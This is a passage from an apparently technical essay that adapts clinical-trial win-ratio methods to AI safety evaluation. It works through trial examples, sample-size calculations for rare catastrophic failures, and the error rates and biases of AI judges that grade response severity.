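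Li simulated trials with 100 patients per group and two continuous outcomes, and counted how often each rule detected a real effect. When the treatment improved only the second outcome, strict priority detected the effect in 2.4% of trials, no more than the false-alarm rate, while the relaxed rules detected it in up to 88%. When the treatment improved both outcomes, the figures were 61% and 78%. Strict priority did best, at 87%, when the treatment improved only the first outcome. It also did best when the treatment improved the first outcome and worsened the second, and in that case a large enough τ made the better treatment look worse. The results for the relaxed rules are somewhat optimistic because they use the best τ for each scenario, which an analyst would not know beforehand.

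The simulation also differs greatly from safety evaluation. Its outcomes were continuous and almost never tied exactly, so the strict rule almost never reached the second outcome. When catastrophes are rare, nearly every pair of single responses ties at the most severe level, so the lower levels already decide almost every comparison. Li's method gives lower-priority outcomes more influence, but an evaluator who worries about catastrophes usually wants to give them less.

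It could even undo the effect of batching. Suppose A's batch of 500 has one catastrophe and 25 minor failures, and B's has no catastrophe and 40 minor failures. Under strict priority, A loses. With τ = 1, a gap of one catastrophe gives *w* = 0.61, so A scores −0.39 for the catastrophe and +0.61 for having fewer minor failures, which puts it slightly ahead. Over all such batches, A goes from trailing by 29 points to leading by about 20. Setting τ to 1 makes a gap of one catastrophe a near tie, but when catastrophes are rare, that is often the only gap the evaluator will see.

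The method that Mou and colleagues propose relaxes priority in a different way. They keep a strict order between groups of outcomes but treat the outcomes within a group as equals:

1. Sort the outcomes into groups, such as death first, then heart attack and stroke together, then hospital admission.
2. Run the pairwise comparison once for every possible order within the groups. Here there are two, one with heart attack before stroke and one with stroke before heart attack.
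3. Add up the wins from all the runs, and divide them by the losses from all the runs.

They call the result the rotation win ratio. The number of runs grows quickly with group size, since five outcomes in one group already have 120 possible orders. They therefore recommend at most four or five outcomes per group.

The rotation method could help AI evaluators who can't agree whether a leaked medical record is worse than dangerous dosing advice. If one model's session contains the leak and the other's contains the bad advice, each model wins under one order and loses under the other, so the pair counts as half a win and half a loss. An evaluator could get the same win difference by grading both failures as serious and recording a tie, although the win ratio would be slightly further from 1. The method doesn't solve the problem of rare catastrophes, because it gives no extra weight to the top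 level.

In SPRINT, the rotation win ratio was 1.32, with a 95% interval of 1.12 to 1.56, and the win difference was 1.4 points. Summing the published wins and losses across levels gives a win ratio of 1.40 and a win difference of 1.7 points, so some of these figures are probably wrong or come from a slightly different calculation.

### DAPA-MI

In the DAPA-MI trial, common, mild outcomes decided a comparison that nominally put death first. The trial gave dapagliflozin, a drug for diabetes and heart failure, or a placebo to 4,017 people who had recently had a heart attack but did not have diabetes or established heart failure. The investigators planned to compare cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions for heart failure. Partway through, without knowing which patients were on the drug, they saw that these events were too rare for the trial to have a good chance of detecting a benefit.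 They switched to a win ratio with seven outcomes, in this order: death, admission for heart failure, another heart attack, an irregular heart rhythm, type 2 diabetes, the severity of heart-failure symptoms (NYHA class), and the loss of at least 5% of body weight.

On the original endpoint, Pocock and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 0.95, meaning that events occurred at almost the same rate in both groups, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.40. On the seven outcomes, the win ratio was 1.34, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.50. The Hospitalist gives the shares as 32.9% wins and 24.6% losses, which makes a win difference of 8.3 points. (It describes them as shares of patients, but they are shares of pairs.)

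Most of that lead came from the last outcome, weight loss, which contributed close to 5 points according to Pocock and colleagues. Diabetes and symptom severity contributed around 1.5 points each, and the first four outcomes each contributed 0.3 points or less in either direction. The American College of Cardiology's *Dapagliflozin in Patients With Myocardial Infarction* (2023) reports that the win ratio fell to 1.20 when the investigators left out weight. It also reports that 2.0% of patients died on the drug and 1.7% on placebo, a difference well within the range of chance. With so few deaths, at least 96% of pairs must have had no winner at the first level.

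A later analysis by members of the trial team reached the same conclusion about the source of the benefit. In *Cardiometabolic outcomes with dapagliflozin after myocardial infarction by baseline ejection fraction*, Erlinge, James and colleagues (2025) split the patients by how well their hearts pumped and found win ratios of 1.38 and 1.32. In both groups, the benefit came mainly from weight loss and better symptom grades, and the drug had no effect on the combined outcome of cardiovascular death and heart-failure admission.

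In fairness, the investigators claimed only a benefit for "cardiometabolic outcomes", not that the drug saved lives. The drug also seems to have prevented some diabetes, which developed in 2.1% of patients instead of 3.9%. Pocock and colleagues were unimpressed, partly because doctors already knew that the drug causes weight loss and helps prevent diabetes. The investigators got a clear answer by replacing an important question, which the trial would have left unresolved, with a less important one. AI evaluators will face the same temptation, because adding a common minor failure to the bottom of the scale is much easier than collecting enough responses to observe catastrophes.

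In the valve-repair trial TRILUMINATE, the first win ratio of 1.48 came from patients' own health ratings, and the same pattern held after the trial added more patients. The American College of Cardiology's *T-TEER for Severe TR* (2024) gives a win ratio of 1.84 for the full group at one year. Health ratings improved by more than 15 points in 49.5% of patients with the device and 25.6% of those without it, but the trial found no significant difference in deaths and valve surgery or in heart failure admissions. Someone who saw the win ratio rise from 1.48 to 1.84 might assume that the evidence on survival had improved too.

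### Reporting wins and losses by level

The standard remedy is to break the result down by severity level, as shown earlier for A and B. Mou and colleagues also recommend this. For DAPA-MI, the breakdown lets a reader quickly see that weight loss contributed more than the other six outcomes combined. Thomsen and colleagues note that two equal win ratios can mean different things if one comes from survival and the other from a slower decline in kidney function.

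They also advise against combining outcomes of vastly different severity. Taken literally, this would rule out a scale that runs from rude replies to mass-casualty attacks. A less drastic version would be to compare models in pairs on minor and serious failures, and count catastrophes separately.

The breakdown by level makes catastrophes easy to miss when they are rare. For A and B, the catastrophic row shows only −0.2 points, which a reader skimming the table will probably dismiss as negligible. Reporting the same data as "two catastrophes in 1,000 responses against none in 1,000" makes the difference much harder to overlook. Adding the break-even weight of 15 would show readers how bad a catastrophe has to be before they should prefer B.

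## Whether pairwise comparison detects differences better than harm rates

Rylance and colleagues write that win statistics increase the power to detect a treatment difference, because they can include every type of event. Power is the chance that a test gives a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. The claim holds for some heart trials but mostly not for AI models with rare failures. How far pairwise comparison falls short depends on which severity levels differ.

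The rivals are the harm rate, the weighted mean harm and the failure rate at the worst level alone. To compare them, we can ask how many responses each one needs for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials*, a review of diabetes trials, tentatively treats power above 80% as a condition for drawing conclusions. For independent responses, the usual formula is:

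n = 7.85 × (V₁ + V₂) / D²

Here n is the number of responses per model, D is the true difference between the models, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of a single response's result for each model. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a harm rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For the win difference, we use the variance of the response scores used earlier to test all pairs.

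Suppose the rates in the worked example are the true long-run rates of Models A and B. Their harm rates are 5.2% and 8%, so n is 7.85 × (0.0493 + 0.0736) / 0.028², or about 1,230 responses per model.

The formula is unreliable for catastrophes because B has none, so an exact test works better. If the models were equally prone to catastrophe, five catastrophes would all come from the same model 6.3% of the time, and six would 3.1% of the time. A therefore has to produce at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. It has an 80% chance of doing so once the expected number reaches 7.9, which takes about 3,950 responses per model.

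The table gives the responses needed per model in four invented cases. The weights are 0, 1, 10 and 100.

| What differs | Harm rate | Win difference | Weighted mean harm | Worst level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every level (minor 4% v 8%, catastrophic 0.1% v 0.2%) | 535 | 535 | 12,000 | 23,500 |
| Only severity (harm rate 3% each, serious 0.5% v 1.5%) | no difference to find | 5.1 million | 1,950 | 1,550 |
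| Only catastrophes (minor 5% each, catastrophic 0.2% v 0) | 190,000 | 172,000 | 3,930 | 3,950 |
| Levels disagree (A and B) | 1,230, A safer | 1,245, A safer | 5,450, B safer | 3,950, B safer |

The win ratio needs about as many responses as the win difference, since their tests are equivalent in large samples. All the figures assume correct grades. The weighted figures in the last two rows are rough, because they depend on about ten catastrophes.

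### Every level favours the same model

When one model's failure rates are all half the other's, an evaluator needs 535 responses to detect the improvement with either the harm rate or the win difference, so ordering failures by severity neither helps nor hurts. The weighted mean requires over 20 times as many responses because a single catastrophe changes the total as much as 100 minor failures, and those jumps take many responses to average out.

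A significant result from 535 responses would almost entirely reflect differences in minor failures. There is a one-in-five chance that neither model would produce any catastrophic failures.

Clinical trials look better for the pairwise method. ATTR-ACT, the trial of tafamidis, compared 441 patients first on death and then on the number of cardiovascular hospital admissions over 30 months. Pocock and colleagues consider its win ratio of 1.70 more impressive than the results of alternative analyses. Pfizer (2020), which makes the drug, gives P-values of 0.0006 for the pairwise test, 0.026 for deaths alone and below 0.0001 for admissions alone. So the pairwise test gave stronger evidence than deaths did, but weaker evidence than admissions. (Pocock and colleagues give a P-value below 0.0001 for the win ratio, which would put it roughly level with admissions.)

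A second outcome can also help detect a difference when the first outcome alone does not. SPYRAL HTN-ON MED tested a procedure on the kidney nerves in 337 patients with high blood pressure. Average blood pressure fell by only 1.9 mmHg more in the treated group than in the control group (P = 0.12), perhaps because control patients had increased their medication. According to Pocock and colleagues, a win ratio that compared blood pressure first and medication second was 1.50 (P = 0.005). The investigators chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weak evidence for the treatment, but it shows how a second outcome can add statistical power.

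Kronthaler and colleagues studied the same effect by simulating IPHAK, a planned trial of screening for a hormonal cause of high blood pressure, with 255 patients per group. The pairwise analysis compared patients first on whether they still had high blood pressure, then on the change in their drug dose. Its power was 87%, compared with 30% for blood pressure alone and 73% for dose alone. Blood pressure decided about a third of the pairs, and dose decided about two thirds.

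They also compared the win ratio with a standard analysis of the time to each patient's first event (death or hospital admission). In some scenarios the win ratio's power was more than 50% higher, but that advantage disappeared when the treatment had almost no effect on death. The simulated events were also very common. In the control group, 30% of patients would die within two years and 85% would be admitted to hospital.

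These gains don't carry over to single AI responses. The pairwise method counts deaths that follow a hospital admission, while a first-event analysis ignores them. A single response has only one grade, so the harm rate can discard only its severity, which affects a pairwise comparison only when both responses did harm.

The pairwise method can still detect a difference with fewer responses than the harm rate if failures are common. Suppose two models each have minor failures in 35% of responses, but one has serious failures in 15% and the other in 25%. Detecting the difference takes 385 responses per model with the harm rate, 247 with the serious-failure rate and 241 with the win difference. Long agent sessions might fail this often. If they do, pairwise comparison would be a sensible choice, although a weighted mean would do about as well.

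### Only severity differs

If two models fail equally often, the harm rate cannot separate them however many responses the evaluator collects. Pairwise comparison can in principle, but when failures are rare it needs too many responses to be practical. If both models have a harm rate of 30%, and 5% of one model's responses are serious failures compared with 15% of the other's, detecting the win difference takes about 3,800 responses per model. That rises to 5.1 million if every failure rate falls tenfold, and to about 5 billion if the rates fall tenfold again.

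Comparing serious-failure rates takes about 140, 1,550 and 15,700 responses in the same three situations. This number grows roughly in proportion to the rarity of the failures, while the number needed for the win difference grows with the cube of that rarity.

Comparing only the harmful responses, suggested earlier as a supplementary figure, needs even fewer responses. At a 3% harm rate, the formula gives a sample size of 28 harmful responses per model, which an evaluator could expect to find in about 930 responses from each. An exact test would need somewhat more.

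Same-prompt pairs help a lot if the models fail on the same prompts. If the two models in the 3% example always failed together, about 1,180 prompts would be enough. If half of their failures coincided, it would take about 11,800, which is far below 5.1 million but still more than comparing serious-failure rates requires.

### Only catastrophes differ

Both models have minor failures in 5% of responses, but only one has catastrophic failures, in 0.2%. Detecting this difference by counting catastrophic failures again takes far less data (3,950 responses per model) than using the win difference (172,000) or the harm rate (190,000).

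The evaluator needs the extra responses to overcome noise from the minor failures. In 1,000 responses, each model should have about 50 minor failures, but the two counts will typically differ by around 10 by chance. The expected difference in catastrophes is 2. That difference grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. To make the expected difference 2.8 times the noise, the evaluator needs nearly 200 times as many responses.

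The frequency of minor failures therefore determines how many responses an evaluator needs to detect a difference in catastrophes. When comparing harm rates, an evaluator needs about 23,000 responses per model if minor failures occur at 0.5%, and 630,000 if they occur at 20%. Pairing by prompt reduces the noise, but if half of the minor failures occur on the same prompts for both models, an evaluator still needs about 100,000 prompts.

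Because of the severity order, the win difference needs about 9% fewer responses than the harm rate to detect a difference between models. It would be hard to justify the method by this saving, since a count of catastrophes needs only about 2% as many responses.

RELIEVE-HF, a trial of a heart implant in 508 patients, shows how an uninformative lower level can obscure a difference. The implant seemed to harm patients whose hearts pumped relatively well, who had 68% more clinical events with it, and to help those whose hearts pumped weakly, who had 45% fewer. Pocock and colleagues report a P-value of 0.0275 for the difference between the two groups' win ratios. Removing the lowest level, a health questionnaire on which the implant had no effect, lowered the P-value to 0.01. An ordinary analysis of all the clinical events, without ranking, gave a P-value below 0.0001. Subgroup results need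 some caution, but the ranking clearly didn't help to find this pattern.

The noise can also come from the top level. EMPEROR-Reduced tested empagliflozin against placebo in patients whose hearts pumped weakly. The drug affected admissions for heart failure more than it affected cardiovascular deaths. Pocock and colleagues reanalysed the trial by comparing pairs of patients first on death, then on admission. The win ratio was 1.34, with a z of 3.99. A Cox model, which compares how quickly the two groups have their first event of either kind, gave a z of 4.41. Since z grows with the square root of the number of patients, the win ratio would have needed about 22% more patients to give equally strong evidence.

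Using more of the admissions data didn't close the gap, so more detailed outcomes do not guarantee more power. Patients on the drug had 104 fewer first admissions and 69 fewer repeat admissions, but z fell slightly, to 3.94 when the analysis compared the number of admissions and to 3.91 when it compared days in hospital. Pocock and colleagues suggest this may be because the drug works best early on, a few patients account for many repeat admissions, or patients change treatment after their first admission.

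A loss of 22% is modest, and an evaluator might accept it to keep deaths at the top of the severity order. The loss is much larger for the AI models in the third row of the table, because the only severity level at which they differ is also by far the rarest.

### The levels disagree

For Models A and B, more data makes the disagreement clearer instead of resolving it. With 1,230 responses per model, there is an 80% chance that A's harm rate will be significantly lower than B's. The chance that A produces the six catastrophes needed for a significant result in B's favor is about 4%. An evaluator who stops at that sample size will probably report that A is safer.

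With 3,950 responses per model, the catastrophe count has an 80% chance of showing a significant advantage for B, and the win difference is almost certain to show one for A. Both results would be correct, because A has fewer failures but more catastrophes.

A weighted mean gives one verdict, but the number of responses it needs depends heavily on the weight of a catastrophe relative to a minor failure:

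| Weight of a catastrophe | Safer model | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 1,890 |
| 10 | A | 25,000 |
| 15 | neither | no number is enough |
| 20 | B | 72,000 |
| 100 | B | 5,450 |
| 1,000 | B | 4,040 |

Near the break-even weight of 15, the models do almost equal total harm, so it is reasonable that telling them apart takes many responses. At very high weights, the weighted mean is practically a count of catastrophes and needs about as many responses as that count does.

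Comparing batches also puts B ahead. With 500 responses per batch, B wins about 64% of pairs, but showing this takes roughly 86 batches (43,000 responses) from each model, about 11 times as many responses as counting catastrophes requires. Most of the information is lost because a batch with three catastrophes loses in the same way as a batch with one.

*Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* (Orué, Dinart and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the two methods produced different results. The data came from 403 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer, some of whom received chemotherapy. Comparing patients on death and then on hospital readmissions gave a win ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.27, which looks like no effect. In a model that adjusted for sex, other illnesses and cancer stage, the death rate was 2.9 times as high with chemotherapy,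 while readmissions were slightly less frequent.

Adjustment explains part of the contrast. Without adjustment, the death rate was 1.6 times as high, and the difference was not significant. When Orué and colleagues compared only patients at the same cancer stage, the win ratio fell to 0.76, just short of significance. Still, someone who reported only the first win ratio would have missed a possible increase in deaths.

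### Testing the levels separately

Orué and colleagues compared a joint frailty model with a win ratio. The joint frailty model estimates one effect on repeated events and another on death, and links them through a "frailty", an unobserved tendency of some patients to do worse on both. The win ratio compares patients first on death, then on the number of repeated events, then on the timing of the last one.

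Each of six simulated scenarios had 500 trials of 400 patients. The treatment lowered the rate of repeat events by 30% and the death rate by 20%.

| Scenario | Power, joint frailty model | Power, win ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 82% | 41% |
| Patients nearly alike | 98% | 59% |
| Patients very different | 69% | 31% |
| Many repeat events, few deaths | 93% | 71% |
| Many deaths, few repeat events | 34% | 35% |
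| Event rates follow a different curve | 56% | 40% |

The base case probably favours the joint model too much, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. The last row is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is much smaller. The two tests also evaluate different hypotheses. The joint test is significant if the treatment affects either outcome in either direction, so it could be significant for a drug that prevents readmissions but kills patients.

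The choice of method can change the required size of a trial by a factor of four or more. For a trial modelled on HF-ACTION, the study of exercise in heart failure, Orué and colleagues calculated that 80% power would require 1,116 patients with the joint model and, under similar assumptions, more than 6,000 with the win ratio with repeat admissions. With larger treatment effects and more similar patients, the figures were 288 and about 1,260.

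The win ratio did detect a difference in actual HF-ACTION data, though. In a subgroup of just over 420 patients, exercise appeared to reduce both deaths and readmissions, but neither effect was quite significant in the unadjusted joint model (P = 0.052 and 0.058). The win ratio was 1.31 (P = 0.023). Combining the two outcomes should help when, as here, the effects are in the same direction.

Graded responses can be compared without a frailty model. The nearest simple equivalent is a chi-squared test of whether two models have the same distribution of grades. In the four cases in the first table, it needs about 660, 1,290, 4,800 and 1,030 responses per model. That is never many more than the best alternative needs, and in two of the cases it is far fewer than the very large samples that the win difference requires. But the test shows only that the models differ, so someone still has to look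 at the levels and decide which difference matters.

Orué and colleagues recommend the joint model over the win ratio if a treatment might have opposing effects on different outcomes. The same advice seems right for AI models, since a change in training could plausibly reduce rude replies but make some rarer failure more likely.

### Ties and planning

An evaluator who plans to use the win ratio needs a guess at the share of ties. Kronthaler and colleagues describe a published approximation which, for groups of equal size and 80% power, works out as:

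n = 20.9 × (1 + T) / ((1 − T) × (ln WR)²)

In this formula, n is the number per group, T is the share of ties and ln WR is the natural logarithm of the win ratio. The formula gives a sample size of about 380 per group to detect a win ratio of 1.5 with 50% ties, 2,400 with 90%, 25,000 with 99% and 250,000 with 99.9%. Choosing a sample size therefore requires an expected share of ties as well as a target win ratio.

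Clinical researchers plan trials this way. The protocol for *Specialist Referral for Cardiovascular Risk in Patients With Prostate Cancer* states that 2,500 participants give 86% power to detect a win ratio of 1.22 if 34% of pairs tie. The formula also gives 86%, but the same trial would have only about 58% power if 60% of pairs tied.

The approximation can be quite inaccurate. For IPHAK it gave a power of 76%, compared with 87% in the simulation. Kronthaler and colleagues suspect the variance estimate is the cause but are not sure. For Models A and B, the approximation gives about 1,515 responses per model instead of 1,245. Evaluators who can guess the rate at each severity level would do better to use those rates directly, since they also determine the share of ties.

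### What a significant win ratio says about catastrophes

Ajufo and colleagues list equal weighting of the levels as one of the win ratio's fallacies. A P-value for the whole comparison therefore doesn't apply to any particular level. It is evidence about catastrophes only if the catastrophic level contributes to the result, and testing that level separately shows whether it does.

PARTNER, the heart-valve trial with few ties, passes that check. Deaths accounted for 18.6 of its 26.8 points of win difference, and Pocock and colleagues give a win ratio for death alone of 1.70, with an interval from 1.23 to 2.38. The worked example fails the check. With 1,000 responses from each model, A's overall lead is significant (z = 2.5), but A has two catastrophic failures and the other model has none. If the models were equally dangerous, two failures would both fall on the same model half the time.

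## How errors in grading severity change the result

The sample sizes above assume that every response has the correct grade, but experts, AI judges and fixed rules all misgrade some responses. Errors at the catastrophic level can distort the result most, because so few responses belong there.

### Who assigns the grades

Expert graders are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive. Most large evaluations therefore use an AI judge, a language model that grades each response against written instructions.

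Rules can also set the severity grade. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the logs of AI agents working with patient records and used rules to grade each error on a four-level scale. The rules put a dose ten times too high at the top level and a dose ten times too low one level below. Such rules are consistent, but no clinician had reviewed the ones used here. Rules also miss errors that their designers didn't think of. The benchmark's original grader, which checks clinical orders by rule, passed all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had removed a required laboratory check.

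A grader can score responses individually or compare two side by side. Scoring them individually suits severity-ordered comparison better because 2,000 grades can settle a million pairs, while side-by-side judging needs a separate decision for every pair and only shows which response is worse. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, had people rank three responses to the same prompt, with 0 for a harmless one. A rank of 1 could mean the mildest of three harmful responses on one prompt and the only harmful response on another, so these ranks can't be used to count catastrophes.

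In OpenAI's human study in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, reviewers saw two responses to the same prompt, in random order and without the models' names, and rated the safety of each one separately from 0 to 3.

### Two severity scales

For its automated grading, OpenAI used a different scale with four levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst-case harm is minor, or harm is extremely unlikely |
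| Low | The worst-case harm is moderate, but unlikely |
| Moderate | The worst-case harm is moderate, with more than a trivial chance of happening |
| High | The worst-case harm is severe, or at least moderate harm is very likely |

A reasoning model assigns the severity level without seeing OpenAI's content policy. Taken literally, the definitions overlap, because a response with an extremely small chance of causing mass deaths fits both the lowest level and the highest. An evaluator of catastrophic risk needs to grade such responses consistently.

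For the medical benchmark in *First, do NOHARM*, three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible clinical actions from 1 (should not be done) to 9 (should be done). An AI system makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out a necessary one. The error is severe if the action's rating was 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7. Ratings from 4 to 6 carry no harm level. An automated grader checks which actions each response recommends.

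An error is downgraded to moderate unless all three physicians call it severe. This protects against one overly strict physician, but it can also hide severe errors. If each physician independently recognized 90% of them, all three would agree on only 73%. That loss is probably acceptable for the benchmark, because severe errors, over 80% of which were omissions, occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. It would be unacceptable for an evaluator who expects only two catastrophes in 1,000 responses, since missing a quarter of them would leave too few to compare.

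### How far AI judges can be trusted

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much a judge's instructions affect its grades. Six models responded to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each response as harmful or not under each of 12 prompts, which defined harm the same way but differed in structure and wording. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt.

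The ranking of the models changed less. The mean rank correlation between prompts (Kendall's tau) was 0.89, where 1 means the same order. Six models form 15 pairs, so two prompts disagreed on the order of slightly less than one pair on average.

The prompts' rankings differed mostly for models in the middle. Zhang redrew the set of requests at random 1,000 times, and in 83.6% of these samples at least two prompts ranked GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders. Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable, but the published figures support this only for DeepSeek V3, the least safe model. MiniMax M2, supposedly the safest, changed places with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of samples.

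Changing the wording of the judge's prompt moved the harmful rate by 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests and by only 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. The smaller shift is still a large relative change, because the average rate for chemical and biological requests was only 5.5%. Zhang had no human grades to show which prompt was most accurate. The judge also gave only yes/no verdicts, so the study can't show how stable a severity scale would be.

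Atil and colleagues tested whether AI judges put harms in the same order as people. They compared students' rankings on 984 prompts with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The AI judges' rankings had an overlap of 0.53 to 0.60 with the students' and 0.70 to 0.79 with each other's. On 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, the students had an overlap of 0.66 with the experts, and the AI judges had 0.44 to 0.57. The AI judges also judged fewer responses harmful than the students did.

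Those judges are now obsolete, but results from 2026 are mixed:

- In *FUSE* (2026), a judge's harm scores had a rank correlation of 0.627 with the average of three experts. The scores were 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, so this judge was too strict where the 2025 judges had been too lenient.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies. For a four-level grading of clinical risk, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67.
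- *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports "strong alignment" between its judge and two experts on whether a counselling reply was harmful. They agreed on 78% to 87% of replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.
- The NOHARM grader agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). But it only had to match a response to actions that physicians had already rated, which is presumably easier than judging severity.

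Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare failures. If one response in 1,000 is catastrophic, a judge that never reports a catastrophe agrees with the experts 99.9% of the time.

### Why most catastrophic flags can be false

Suppose 0.1% of responses are catastrophic. A grader flags 90% of these as catastrophic, but also wrongly flags 0.5% of all other responses. In 100,000 responses, that gives:

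| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not catastrophic | 500 | 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | 590 | 99,410 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 590 flagged responses, about 15%, are catastrophic. The grader is rarely wrong about a response that isn't catastrophic, but there are 999 of those for every catastrophe. At the severe error rates in NOHARM, 84% to 98% of the same grader's flags would be correct. Good results on a benchmark where failures are common therefore don't show that a grader will work when they are rare.

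Reducing false flags helps more than catching the last few catastrophes. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would only increase the share of flags that are correct from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would increase it to 47%. Pinterest has this problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, therefore tune their labelling prompts mainly to avoid false flags, as long as the prompts still detect enough violations.

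Real judges can do much worse than the one in this example. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses AI judges to look for problems from unsafe advice to cut-off text. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that a second judge re-examined 140,000 failures flagged by the first and failed to corroborate 94% of them. On a set of synthetic test cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were correct.

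A judge's accuracy also depends on what it gets to read. Ghafouri's judges wrongly flagged 56% of correct runs when they saw only the agent's final answer and had to give an overall verdict. When they also saw the agent's actions, they caught every top-severity error but still wrongly flagged around 40% of correct runs. Adding the records system's responses cut false alarms to 6–8%, but the judges then missed 3–8% of top-severity errors. These miss rates are rough because there were only 12 such errors.

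### How false flags decide pairs

A response wrongly graded catastrophic loses to every response not graded catastrophic, and the pairwise rule never compares the two at lower severity levels. If both models had the error rates in the table above, false catastrophic grades would settle 85% of the pairs decided at the catastrophic level.

Grading errors barely change the overall result when single responses are compared, but when batches are compared, false flags count as much as real catastrophes. The table below uses Models A and B again. A fails catastrophically in 0.2% of responses, and B never does. The grader catches 90% of catastrophes.

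| Wrongly flagged, A and B | Catastrophic flags per 1,000 responses, A and B | Batches of 500: pairs A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grading | 2 and 0 | 36% |
| 0.5% and 0.5% | 6.8 and 5 | 43% |
| 0.5% and 1% | 6.8 and 10 | 76% |

Equal false-flag rates make the models harder to tell apart, but B still wins most pairs. With unequal rates, as in the last row, A looks safer at the catastrophic level even though it produced every real catastrophe. Collecting more responses makes this error more likely to reach statistical significance. With about 12,700 responses per model, a simple comparison of flags has an 80% chance of showing a significant advantage for A.

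A smaller gap between the grader's false-flag rates can also hide the difference between the models. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of A's responses as catastrophic, wrongly flagging 0.68% of B's is enough to make the two models' catastrophic failure rates look equal.

A grader's error rate may well differ between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. When a judge and a model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that judges may also favour writing that resembles their own, and that the formatting of refusals can distort safety scores.

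*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly changed labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreement and higher. The model rankings stayed much the same, with mean rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. But the benchmark's report notes that testing random errors doesn't rule out systematic bias.

### Correcting the rates

If the grader's error rates are known, an evaluator can work backwards from the share of flagged responses to the true rate:

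True rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

For the 100,000 responses above, this gives (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%, the correct rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a sample that people have also graded. In one of its examples, where a judge marks 30% of answers correct, about 200 human-graded answers are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

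When failures are rare, the correction needs far more human-graded responses, because a small error in the estimated false-flag rate can change the result substantially. If the evaluator estimated the false-flag rate at 0.45% instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.16%. An estimate of 0.55% would give 0.04%, and 0.6% would give a negative number. Estimating the false-flag rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 76,000 human-graded responses that aren't catastrophic, and an evaluator who can get that many human grades has little need for the judge.

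Applying the same correction for judge error to two models is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and a shared correction gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model. Fiedler advises calculating Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-flag rate, separately for each model.

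But this check is too coarse for rare catastrophes. The grader in the base-rate example has an excellent J of 0.895, but most of its flags are false. J for Model B falls by only 0.005 between the last two rows of the table for A and B, while Fiedler's confidence intervals for the difference in J between two models were 0.2 to 0.3 wide.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that error rates measured on one agent can't generally be applied to another. It recommends auditing a random sample in which every item has a known chance of selection.

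### Checking the flags and the rest

The most useful remedy is probably to have experts review every catastrophic flag and correct any wrong grades. In the false-winner example, this means reading about 17 responses for every 1,000 from each model. If the experts were always right, A would have 1.8 confirmed catastrophes per 1,000 responses on average and B would have none.

Reviewing the outputs that the grader flagged as catastrophic doesn't find the catastrophes it missed, and it may miss more of one model's than the other's. Suppose two models each produce ten catastrophes, and the grader catches nine of the first model's and six of the second's. Review would confirm those nine and six, so the second model would look safer only because the grader missed more of its failures.

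Experts therefore also need to review some unflagged responses, but they learn little from a small sample. In the 100,000 responses above, the ten missed catastrophes are among 99,410 unflagged responses, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. Even if the experts find none, the rate among unflagged responses could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 300 missed catastrophes.

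Sampling suspicious responses more heavily can help. Dobi and colleagues give items with higher risk scores a better chance of selection, then weight each sampled item by the inverse of that chance to keep the estimate unbiased. But if the failures that the judge misses also get low risk scores, the sample will rarely include them, and any one that is included may be weighted to represent thousands of responses.

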